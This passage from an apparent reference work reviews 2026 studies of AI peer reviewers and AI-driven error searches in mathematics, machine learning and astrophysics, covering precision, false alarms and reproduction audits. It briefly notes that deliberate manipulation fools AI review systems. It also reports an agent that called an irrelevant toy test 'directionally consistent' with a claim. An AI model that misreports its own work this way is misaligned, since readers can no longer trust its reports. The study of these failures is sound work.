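Biswas and colleagues' survey at AAAI-26 recorded what people thought of the AI reviews, not how many of the criticisms were right. Three studies from 2026 address that question more directly, though their results seem at first to conflict. Scientists who graded individual criticisms found most of the AI ones correct. In a test on papers from leading journals, most of the models recommended revising or rejecting nearly every paper. In a comparison with well-paid human reviewers, the AI reviews did better on every measure.

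### Grading one criticism at a time

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to grade reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. About half were faculty members, and all graded only papers in their own subfield. The team had the journal's first-round reviews of each paper, and gave the manuscript as it stood before those reviews to three AI reviewers, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each AI reviewer was an agent that could open the supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for sites that might hold the published paper or its reviews.

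The team split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. A scientist first marked a criticism correct if the problem existed and the reviewer had stated it clearly, and incorrect if there was even slight doubt. The scientist then gave a correct criticism 2 points for significance if it would help improve the paper, 1 if it was marginal, such as pointing out a typo, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. If it scored at least 1, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For each paper, the scientist picked the best and worst human reviews for comparison.

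| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Between 14% and 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong or unclear, about twice the rate of the best human reviewer. The AI reviewers compensated by raising more important points when they were right. GPT-5.2 earned top marks significantly more often than the best human, while the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer.

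The team had told the AI reviewers to report at most five significant issues. It calls this limit a stricter bar for the AI, but the limit probably raised the AI's average grade, because human reviewers also listed minor issues. The best human review contained about five criticisms with top marks, compared with only about 2.4 in GPT-5.2's. That may be why the scientists, comparing whole reviews, thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human on only 48.6% of the papers. The other two models each did so on about 30%. The scientists also knew which reviews came from an AI, which could have biased them in either direction.

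Two specialists independently graded 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but because most criticisms were correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. For the AI criticisms, the published agreement figures imply that when one specialist called a criticism wrong, the other did so only about half the time. The overall error rate is more trustworthy than any single verdict, and an author who asks two colleagues whether a criticism is correct may get different answers.

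### Typical faults

The scientists also commented on the reviews, and the team sorted 260 complaints about the AI into 16 kinds. The most common, with 54 comments, was that the AI lacked knowledge of a field's normal practices. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for an outsider to reproduce it. The scientist who graded this criticism agreed that the information was missing, but explained that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep it internally and nobody expects them to publish it.

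In another 46 comments, the AI made demands that were too harsh or outside the scope of the paper. In 37 cases, it said something was missing that the paper included. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, which underestimate fine particles there. The manuscript described the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. Kim, Yoon and colleagues blame such mistakes on the agents' limited memory. When an agent has read more than it can hold, it summarises the earlier material and loses details.

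An author can answer the complaint about air pollution in a minute by quoting the line numbers. The CERN complaint is less wrong. It is also harder to answer, because the author has to explain the field's practices to an outsider. An editor from another field might side with the critic.

### What only the AI reviewers noticed

About 26% of the AI criticisms (95% confidence interval 16% to 35%) did not appear in any of the human reviews. This figure is approximate because the team used another language model to match criticisms. The scientists rated 82% of these unmatched criticisms as correct and gave 48% of them top marks. An AI review contained 4.2 criticisms on average, so roughly every second review included one top-rated criticism that no human reviewer had raised.

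Many of the AI's strengths involved work that people skip because it is tedious. The scientists praised its checks of statistics and methods in 45 comments and its reading of the authors' code in 28. In a paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in the text with the algorithm and the released code. It found that a reader could not tell which of two versions of the method the authors had run. No other reviewer had noticed this. The scientist was impressed and admitted that they don't check code regularly because it takes too long.

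The three AI reviewers also repeated each other more often than the human reviewers did. When the team paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, 21% of the AI pairs made the same point, compared with 3% of the human pairs. If three AI models raise the same objection, an author therefore has less reason to believe it than if three people had raised it independently.

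### Nine and a half minutes per criticism

The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes of expert time per criticism. Two people graded 908 of them, so a single grading took a little over seven minutes on average. At nine and a half minutes each, an AI review with four criticisms takes about 40 minutes of expert time. Finding one GPT-5.2 criticism that earns top marks takes about 16 minutes, including the time spent on those that don't.

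These times are far below the 22 hours per real error in the invented example near the start of this reference, partly because the tasks differ. The scientists only had to judge whether a criticism was right and mattered, while an author may also have to go back to the data and answer the critic. The scientists did have to read the paper, which an author already knows, but they graded about 35 criticisms per paper and could spread the reading time over all of them.

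The time needed to check a review depends on the number of criticisms as much as the time each one takes. Kim, Yoon and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 with their own instructions and got 4.7 criticisms per paper. OpenAIReview, a public tool, produced 18.6 using the same model. At nine and a half minutes per criticism, checking the longer review would take almost three hours.

### Harsh verdicts on published papers

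Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested four language models, two proprietary and two open-weight, on 200 articles that had already passed peer review. The articles were published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Each model wrote a report on every article without being told where it had appeared. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of the 800 reports (75.6%).

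That average describes none of the four models well. The most lenient recommended sending back 35 of the 200 articles (17.5%), and the harshest recommended sending back all of them. The other two must therefore have made the remaining 370 such recommendations, an average of 92.5% of the articles each.

Hamroun treats the harsh recommendations as a sign of low specificity, meaning that the models often fault sound papers, but a call for major revision doesn't prove a false alarm. Some of the 200 articles probably contain serious errors that their reviewers missed. A model can also point out a real weakness, such as a small sample, and demand changes that an editor would consider unnecessary. The criticism is then true but the verdict too severe, as with GPT-5.2's complaint about the CERN paper. Editors also often ask for major revisions to papers they later publish. To count the false alarms,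 somebody would have to grade the individual criticisms in the 800 reports.

The disagreement between models is stronger evidence against relying on their verdicts. On at least 82.5% of the articles, the harshest model recommended major changes and the most lenient did not, so at least one of them was wrong. A model that sends back every paper also doesn't help an editor tell which ones are bad. Other models err in the opposite direction, and *All Accept, No Reject* (2026) describes a "yes-bias", with some models accepting more than 98% of manuscripts.

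Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article and had the models review them again. Each model found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws. Human reviewers were not obviously better in two older trials cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira, finding about a third of ten major errors in one and an average of 2.6 out of nine in the other. The flaws were different, so the comparison is rough. A harsh verdict doesn't show that a model found the flaw, since a model that rejects everything also rejects the papers with planted flaws.

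How many errors an AI reviewer finds also depends on its setup and on the kind of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a test with 177 planted errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. Two open-weight reviewers that specialised in machine learning found fewer than 3% of the errors, even in machine-learning papers. A system called Skepthical found 82% of one broad class of errors in astrophysics. Most reviewers did better on blatant errors than on subtle ones. Faulty reasoning seems especially hard to catch, according to *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2026).

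### Better than paid reviewers

The most favourable result for AI comes from two Harvard researchers, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They compared AI with human reviewers working under good conditions, using reviews from Harvard's rapidPeer service, which is run by an institute that King directs. The service pays outside experts well to read a colleague's draft in full before it goes to a journal. Reviewers write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality.

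The sample included all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted between 2019 and 2026, with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the AI reviews against the human ones, so no model graded a review from its own developer. It ranked each pair overall and in up to seven areas: theory, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It also rated each review from 0 to 10. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the judge preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). This prevents a preference for whichever review comes first from deciding the result.

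King and Worthington found that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area. The judge based the overall ranking on the reviews alone, but still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when later given the full manuscript as well. Three former editors of leading journals each judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing who wrote each review. They chose the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report.

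The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. The 45 scientists found the opposite when they compared AI with the best human reviewers. But King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript, which can miss the scientists' most common complaint. The CERN criticism would pass this check because the information was absent from the paper.

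AI judges may also be unreliable. Kim, Yoon and colleagues built an automatic grader to replace their scientists in future tests. It gave top marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists had given them to 60%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53% and 50%. The comparison isn't exact, because the automatic test used slightly fewer papers and a newer version of the agent software, but those differences don't easily explain why the gap was 29 percentage points for one model and three for the other. The team says one of the grader's faults is that it is too lenient on technically detailed criticisms, and AI reviews contain a lot of technical detail.

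King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether the judge was rewarding the writing, and they report that the AI won by every criterion they measured. The editors' choices also support their findings. But the computational biologist Heng Li doubts that an editor who hasn't studied the paper closely can judge the scientific depth of a review. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), Li points to another study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

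### Why the results differ

The three studies used different models for different jobs and measured success differently.

| | Grading of single criticisms | Verdicts on published papers | Comparison with paid reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 82 manuscripts before review | 200 published articles | 124 drafts before submission |
| AI reviewers | Three agents with code and web access | Four language models | Claude Opus 4.8, with and without web search |
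| Task | Up to five significant criticisms | A report with a recommendation | Constructive advice for the author |
| Measure | Grades from scientists in the subfield | Share of harsh verdicts and of planted flaws found | Preferences of an AI judge and three editors |
| Result | 82–86% of AI criticisms correct | 75.6% harsh, 17–60.5% of flaws found | AI ranked higher in 87–100% of pairs |

These results can all be true, because a model could make five criticisms of a paper, get four right, miss the paper's worst flaw and recommend rejection. An editor might still prefer that review to a human one with two correct points. Results also depend on the journal and model. King and Worthington mention a comparison on 119 articles from *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, on 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI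 reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

"Significance" also has two meanings here. The 45 scientists judged whether a criticism mattered to the paper, and the AI did well. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, tested whether GPT-4o could judge if a paper mattered to its field. They had it assess papers from two finance conferences and checked which ones appeared in the top three finance journals within two years. The model's judgements of correctness and exposition helped to predict publication in those journals, but its judgements of originality and significance did not. Publication is an imperfect measure of originality and significance, but a model that can find the weak point in an analysis may still be unable to judge whether the result is important.

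### Helpful advice and true accusations

King and Worthington measured how useful a review is to an author who wants one. Such an author can ignore the bad suggestions, so one wrong comment in five does little harm. But someone who posts the same five comments publicly, or sends them to a journal as evidence that a paper is unsound, makes one false accusation. A review can therefore be high quality even if its precision is too low for public criticism or complaints to journals.

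The first study's 86% is the closest thing to a precision figure, and even that rate would leave many false accusations. If GPT-5.2's mistakes were spread at random, more than four in ten reviews with four criticisms would contain at least one that was wrong or unclear. Running it on 10,000 papers would produce about 40,000 criticisms, including around 5,600 that were wrong or unclear. Experts would need more than 6,000 hours to check all 40,000 at nine and a half minutes each.

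Precision would probably be lower still in a search for serious errors. Almost every manuscript could be improved, but far fewer contain an error that overturns a conclusion. Many of the criticisms that the scientists marked as correct were requests for more detail or another test, which are little evidence that a paper's result is wrong. The AI reviewers also seemed biased toward criticizing, since every review contained at least two criticisms even though the instructions allowed an empty one. In mathematics, a reader can sometimes settle an alleged error by checking the proof, but most of these criticisms needed a specialist's judgement.

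Even useful advice becomes a burden when authors have to answer all of it. Li recalls seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing. He worries about authors who must reply to each point, and less about AI reviews that authors may ignore. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can do a reviewer's job of improving a paper, but wants publication decisions made by an accountable editor and human reviewers the editor trusts.

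### Fooling an AI reviewer

The planted-error tests used papers whose authors weren't trying to deceive the AI, but some authors will try. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) reports on one method, the stylistic rewrites that Baumann and colleagues tested. The review system described in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found more errors than the others in its test, and users considered it helpful, but deliberate manipulation often worked on it and on competing systems.

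Because of this weakness, an AI review that finds no problems is poor evidence that a paper is sound. The weakness could also skew a large search for errors, because honest authors would get the usual share of false alarms while an author who had prepared a paper to mislead the model might get none.

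## AI error searches in mathematics and machine learning, where claims can be tested

The specialists who graded AI reviews often disagreed about which AI criticisms were wrong, but some errors leave less room for opinion. A single counterexample refutes a theorem, and anyone with enough computing power can run a machine-learning paper's code and compare the output with the published table. Whoever finds such an error can do much of the checking before contacting the author.

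### Searching for counterexamples

A theorem states that something is true in every case that meets certain conditions. A counterexample is a case that meets the conditions but for which the conclusion is false. For example, *n* = 40 is a counterexample to the claim that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards, because it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The claim is true for the first 40 values, so a person who tried a few would probably believe it. A reader can check the counterexample on a phone without knowing who found it or how.

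In October 2026, MathArena, a project that evaluates AI models on mathematics, published a search for counterexamples in recent arXiv papers. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich and one of the study's five authors, describes the search in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team had GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, extract each paper's main theorems and look for explicit counterexamples. After a verification step, each paper fell into one of four classes.

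| Class | Meaning | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge | The intention is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | An error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major | A central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

Verifying a counterexample means checking first that it meets the theorem's conditions and breaks its conclusion, which is often a short calculation, and then that the model extracted the right theorem. For example, an author might state only on page 2 that all graphs in the paper are finite. A model that misses this line could produce an infinite graph that refutes a theorem the author never stated. Software can often do the first check, but the second requires reading the paper. Gehrunger does not say whether people or another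 model did the verifying, so it is safest to treat the percentages as counts of errors that the model reported, not errors that the authors have accepted.

Most of the counterexamples did not threaten a paper's main result. In the earlier group, 422 papers had a counterexample, and 39 of those papers had a major one. Someone who sent an email about each of the 422 would send about 11 emails for every central claim that needed reworking. Many authors would still be glad to hear of a minor error they can fix in one line. Edge cases are more likely to annoy them. For instance, a theorem about the average of a list of numbers fails for an empty list, but no reader would think the author had meant empty lists.

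### Why major errors became rarer

Gehrunger thinks major errors fell mainly because authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they now do this before posting a paper. Over a quarter of arXiv papers also began acknowledging AI use in August and September. He adds that errors may be harder for a model to find in an argument that AI partly wrote, in which case some of them would still be there.

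Even if Gehrunger's main explanation is right, the true error rate may have fallen less than the table suggests. Authors who check a draft with a model remove the errors that kind of model can find. If MathArena then searches the paper with a similar model, it will find few errors, even though those that neither model can detect may be as common as before.

Chance may also have contributed to the fall, because the later group contained only two papers with major errors. At the earlier rate it would have contained about eight, and the probability of two or fewer would be about 1%. But the 95% confidence interval for the later rate runs from about 0.2% to 5%, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. The rise in papers without any counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much too large to be chance. Planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs would help show whether papers have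 improved or their errors have become harder for a model to find.

The fall also affects the burden on authors. In the later group, 54 papers had a counterexample and two of these errors were major, so a sender would now write 27 emails per major error instead of 11. If careful authors keep checking their drafts, unsolicited searches of new papers will find fewer and fewer major errors, while older papers will still contain errors that nobody has looked for.

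### Five flags and Theorem 17

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a smaller search. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara in Mexico, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged a mistake in five of them. He checked each flag himself before relying on it, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the flags were counterexamples to stated theorems.

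One of the five papers was his own, published in 2023 with Ramón H. Ruiz-Medina, his former PhD student. It is about sets of points and the symmetries that move those points. A map from such a set to itself is equivariant if applying a symmetry before the map gives the same result as applying it afterwards. He and Ruiz-Medina studied how many maps one must add to the reversible equivariant maps so that combining them produces all the equivariant maps.

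The mistake concerned kernels. The kernel of a map records which points the map sends to the same place. Suppose a symmetry swaps *a* with *a′* and *b* with *b′*. If an equivariant map sends *a* and *b* to the same point, it must also send *a′* and *b′* to the same point. Another equivariant map could merge *a* with *b′*, and would then have to merge *a′* with *b*. The two maps have different kernels, although both merge the pair *a*, *a′* with the pair *b*, *b′*. The paper deals with more complicated cases, but its calculations also depend on getting the kernels right.

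Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in the last section was entirely correct. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol flagged for him that the proof of Theorem 17 described some kernels wrongly, and its output indicated that the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description. Ruiz-Medina had pointed out the same problem a few months earlier, so the flag was right. Whether the theorem holds is less certain until somebody redoes the calculation. If it does hold, MathArena's search could not have caught this mistake, because the search looks for counterexamples and a true theorem has none.

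For Castillo-Ramirez, the main advantage is that he can check a flag quickly. If someone shows him why a lemma fails for *n* = 2, he can confirm it in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But five correct flags are too few to establish high precision, since a tool that was right only 55% of the time would get five in a row about once in 20 attempts. He also does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers.

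### An error in 99.2% of papers

Machine-learning papers contain mathematics too, along with tables, descriptions of experiments and often code. *To Err Is Human* used GPT-5 to search 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal for objective mistakes, and to filter out false positives. It flagged at least one error in 2,481 papers (99.2%) and an average of 4.7 per paper.

To measure precision, the researchers randomly selected 60 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a reader. They examined all 316 flags in these papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They considered 86 of the confirmed mistakes substantive, so about 27% of the flags were both right and important, even in a sample chosen for having potentially substantive mistakes. The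 researchers graded the flags themselves and had an interest in the checker doing well.

The 99.2% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many papers are unreliable. Some of the flagged papers may contain no real mistake, and many of the real mistakes are small. One paper, for example, gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. The checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they had appeared. It also marked as minor 24 of the 86 mistakes that the researchers considered substantive.

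One of the most serious mistakes was in a theorem about a neural network that turns graphs into numerical summaries. The theorem stated that two different graphs could never get the same summary, provided that the network's component functions never gave two different inputs the same output. The checker objected to a step in the proof. A researcher then built a counterexample to show that the theorem itself was false:

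1. Take two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes of the first graph have the values 0 and 2, and those of the second have 1 and 3.
2. Let the network exchange 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. This rule satisfies the theorem's condition, since no two values become the same.
3. The first graph's nodes now have the values 1 and 3, and the second graph's nodes have 0 and 2.
4. The network's last step collects the old and new values without recording which were which. Both graphs get the summary {0, 1, 2, 3}.

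An author who receives only the checker's objection has to work out whether the theorem is false or just needs a better proof. An author who also receives the counterexample can see in a minute that the theorem is false. In another paper, a single invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

The false positives were also often easy to explain. In one case, the software that converted a PDF to text dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as an error. In another, an author had used *Z* for a quantity that usually has a different symbol. An author can dismiss such a flag quickly, but the search produced around 11,650 flags, and checking them all at ten minutes each would take more than 1,900 hours. The checker cost less than $0.50 per paper, so the whole search cost under $1,250.

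### Comparing papers with their code

A critic with access to the code can give the author more specific evidence to check. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built an AI system called AuditOwl that compares a paper's claims with its code, which they describe in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers, and it could retrieve code for 87. After a second AI pass tried to refute the findings, 609 discrepancies remained. Each cited specific places in the paper and the code, and about half came with a test that the reader could run.

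Eleven machine-learning researchers graded 120 of the findings and judged only 1.7% incorrect, or 10% either incorrect or trivial. This is much better than the GPT-5 checker's 83.2% precision, partly because these claims are easier to check. A reader with the relevant passage and code side by side can quickly see that the paper describes one procedure and the code carries out another. It takes longer to establish whether the difference affects the conclusion.

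Running a test can also show which criticisms matter. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports on a twelve-week experiment in which AI agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. An editor turned 276 of the AI reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the study's headline conclusion. So did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. Anyone who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed those 24, and about half of the criticisms they checked would have left the headline conclusion standing. These rates come from studies written by AI agents and may not apply to human papers.

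Reviewers who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these openly disclosed the limitation. Editors of medical journals similarly complain that AI-written letters criticize papers for limitations the papers already disclose.

### The audit of ICML's top papers

The most ambitious checks rerun a paper's experiments. In July 2026, the US company SAI published an audit of the 168 papers that ICML chose from 23,918 submissions for oral presentation. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, SAI's AI system read each paper, downloaded its code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the published claims. More than a third of the papers had no public code.

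SAI reproduced over 40% of the claims in 34 papers and over 80% in only eight. Two Chinese reports give different totals for these counts. 机器之心 gives 105 completed reproductions, while *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives 92 papers with at least five testable claims. With either total, fewer than one paper in ten passed the 80% mark.

SAI has a commercial interest in these numbers. It did the audit with its own product, SAI Review, and a poor result for peer review helps advertise that product. Its co-founder Chenhao Tan, a professor at the University of Chicago, also leads the group that built the reviewing tool OpenAIReview, according to the UChicago Data Science Institute.

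The reasons for the failures matter more than the total. Some papers had code that did not run, and others had missing files, incomplete instructions or outdated software libraries. Four papers depended on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. SAI also skipped some experiments, stopped some early and lacked the hardware for others. The median paper scored 28% to 30% with these experiments included and 42% to 50% without them.

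Cost explains much of this. SAI estimated that a full rerun of the median paper would cost about $8,900 at Google's cloud prices. A rerun would cost more than $100,000 for each of 17 papers, and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive one.

### Why a failed reproduction is not a refutation

A false claim should fail when someone reruns the experiment, but a true claim will also fail if a file is missing. Suppose an agent tests 100 claims, of which 90 are true. It fails to reproduce all ten false claims, but also 45 of the true ones because of broken code or limited hardware. Only ten of its 55 failures, or 18%, involve a false claim. An agent that often fails for practical reasons will produce many such false alarms.

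News reports can add to the confusion. 程 writes that 58 of the 92 papers could no longer be reproduced, but 58 is just the 92 papers minus the 34 in which SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims. A paper with two out of five claims reproduced would be among the 58. 程 does warn that failing to reproduce a result is very different from showing that somebody faked it.

Two of SAI's findings were much closer to refutations. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version had trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Another printed a table of scores from an AI judge, but the public code contained neither the judge nor a script that could have produced the scores. A reader can confirm the first contradiction by counting parameters, without rerunning the training. The authors could answer the second finding by releasing the missing code.

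In a larger effort the same summer, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the research platform AlphaXiv invited people to use coding agents to reproduce ICML papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results, so an author who heard from only one team could have received either a confirmation or an accusation.

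Few participants can have rerun a large experiment in full. The organisers offered $20 in computing credit to each of the first 750 people who joined and applied, according to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). Some agents therefore ran smaller tests, and occasionally the tests were unrelated to the claim. One paper claimed that a system for recommending AI agents also worked on an unfamiliar marketplace. In a logbook from the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, an agent tested this claim by giving a language model five maths problems. The model solved four, and the agent called the result "directionally consistent" with the claim, though it labelled the test as toy-scale. A language model's score on maths problems is not evidence for or against a claim about a recommender system.

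A successful rerun can mislead too, because faulty code produces the same wrong number every time. In the experiment with AI agents that Maier describes, one agent audited its own submission after an editor's warning and found that the benchmark's answers had leaked into its test. Anyone who reran the original code would presumably have got the same 91.7% accuracy. Without the leak, accuracy was 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

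## 872 claimed errors in astrophysics papers

In November 2026 Casey Handmer, a physicist by training who founded the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, announced on X that he had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to search astrophysics papers for mistakes. His website listed 872 "major errors". On 19 November Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers at the NSF-Simons Institute for Cosmic Origins, replied that many of these were the AI's errors, not the astronomers'. Disputes in astrophysics can last for years because researchers more often disagree about how to interpret faint light or how far they can simplify a simulation than about a theorem, which a counterexample can refute in minutes.

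### From 150,000 papers to 659

Handmer wrote in his post that his team had indexed about 150,000 papers, audited 50,000 and checked "thousands more" with increasing thoroughness. He said it had found "nearly 1000 major errors that got cited many times", most of them still uncorrected. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) went through the website to find out what each stage involved.

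| Stage | Papers | Share of the index | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | About 150,000 | 100% | Collected the papers |
| Screen | 50,269 | 34% | Looked for surface signs of trouble |
| Detailed check | 659 | 0.4% | Looked for scientific errors and reported 872 |

The screen checked for stock phrases typical of paper mills, text shared between papers, retractions, leftover chatbot phrases and reminders such as "TODO" that authors had forgotten to delete. It found very little wrong. A paper can pass all these tests and still have a fatal mistake in its main equation, so "audited" overstates what this stage checked.

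The screen is also weak evidence about how many astronomers use AI, because an author can get past a search for chatbot phrases just by deleting a sentence like "Certainly, here is your abstract". *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, a blog post by an astrophysics journal editor (telescoper, 2026), discusses a study that used word frequencies to estimate that more than half of recent astronomy papers were written with help from a language model. Very few of them declared it. The estimate depends on a model of how often certain words would have appeared if chatbots had never existed, so it could be quite inaccurate.

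The team first checked the 200 most-cited papers in detail, then added 459 in a later pass. According to Durrett, all 872 claimed errors came from these 659 papers. The "thousands more" in Handmer's post may refer to some stage in between.

### What the headline suggests

Each number in the post may be accurate, but a reader who sees 150,000 papers and nearly 1,000 errors in consecutive sentences will probably assume the errors came from all 150,000 papers. That would be one major error for every 172 papers, which sounds believable and even rather reassuring. The actual figure is 872 errors in 659 papers, or about four for every three.

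The second figure is a reason to be suspicious of the audit. The GPT-5 checker described in the previous section flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of machine-learning papers, and MathArena's counterexample search, described in Proofs and Prompts, reported a major error in at most 6% of mathematics papers. Those searches covered other fields and used different definitions of a serious error. Highly cited astrophysics papers could also contain more mistakes than expected, or a few bad papers could account for many of the 872. But 1.3 major errors per paper is high enough that the first thing to check is what Claude counted as major.

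The large total therefore made the search look much broader than it was and hid an error rate that might have made readers suspicious. Applying that rate of 1.3 errors per paper to the full index, which would give almost 200,000 major errors, would be just as misleading. The most-cited papers are not a fair sample of the rest, and nobody has shown that the 872 claimed errors are real.

The word "uncorrected" has a similar problem. If a claimed error is a false positive, the authors have nothing to correct, so it will stay on the list of uncorrected errors indefinitely.

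### The metals in galaxies

Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew, and Durrett published Torrey's analysis. The first claim on Handmer's list concerned *The origin and evolution of the galaxy mass-metallicity relation*, a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins, Faucher-Giguère and colleagues.

Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal. Stars make metals and release them into the surrounding gas, and large galaxies usually have a higher proportion of metals in their gas than small ones. This pattern is called the mass-metallicity relation. Ma and colleagues simulated how it developed over cosmic history and reported that their simulated galaxies agreed reasonably well with real ones.

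Astronomers estimate the amount of oxygen in a distant galaxy's gas from its light. They split the light into colours and compare the brightness of lines produced by elements such as oxygen, nitrogen and hydrogen. They then use a formula called a calibration to convert the brightness ratios into an amount of oxygen. For the same galaxy, one calibration can give several times as much oxygen as another.

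Claude objected that the agreement with observations depended on mixing calibrations across redshift, which means using different formulas for galaxies at different distances and therefore from different periods. This is a sensible concern. Suppose calibration A gives a nearby galaxy eight oxygen atoms for every 10,000 hydrogen atoms, while calibration B gives the same galaxy five. Calibration B gives an early galaxy four. Someone who uses A for the nearby galaxy and B for the early one will conclude that oxygen doubled over time. Using B for both gives a rise of only a quarter.

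Using one formula throughout does not solve the problem, though. Astronomers worked out many of the calibrations on nearby galaxies, and the gas in early galaxies was different, so a formula that works well for nearby galaxies may be wrong for early ones. The researcher has to choose between imperfect comparisons and be open about the choice.

Torrey thought the claim that the simulations matched observations was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence. He did not consider it an error, "let alone a moderate one". His wording suggests that the website had graded the problem as moderate, even though the announcement described all 872 errors as major.

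He also criticised the audit's proposed correction, which was not a sentence, was barely readable, and put too much weight on a calibration called PP04. Astronomers generally avoid relying so heavily on any single calibration because they know how uncertain each one is. An author who accepted the correction would have replaced a slightly optimistic summary with something most specialists would consider worse.

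Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the paper. According to Durrett, he is an author of one of the papers that the audit marked with a green dot as critiquing the claim. Researchers often publish work that disagrees with an earlier paper, usually without believing that the paper needs a correction. If Claude treated such work as evidence of an error, it may have labeled some ordinary scientific disagreements as major errors.

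### The push from a supernova

The fourth item on the list concerned a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel, Kereš and colleagues, *How to model supernovae in simulations of star and galaxy formation*. The AI objected that one step in the method broke the exact conservation of momentum that the paper claimed.

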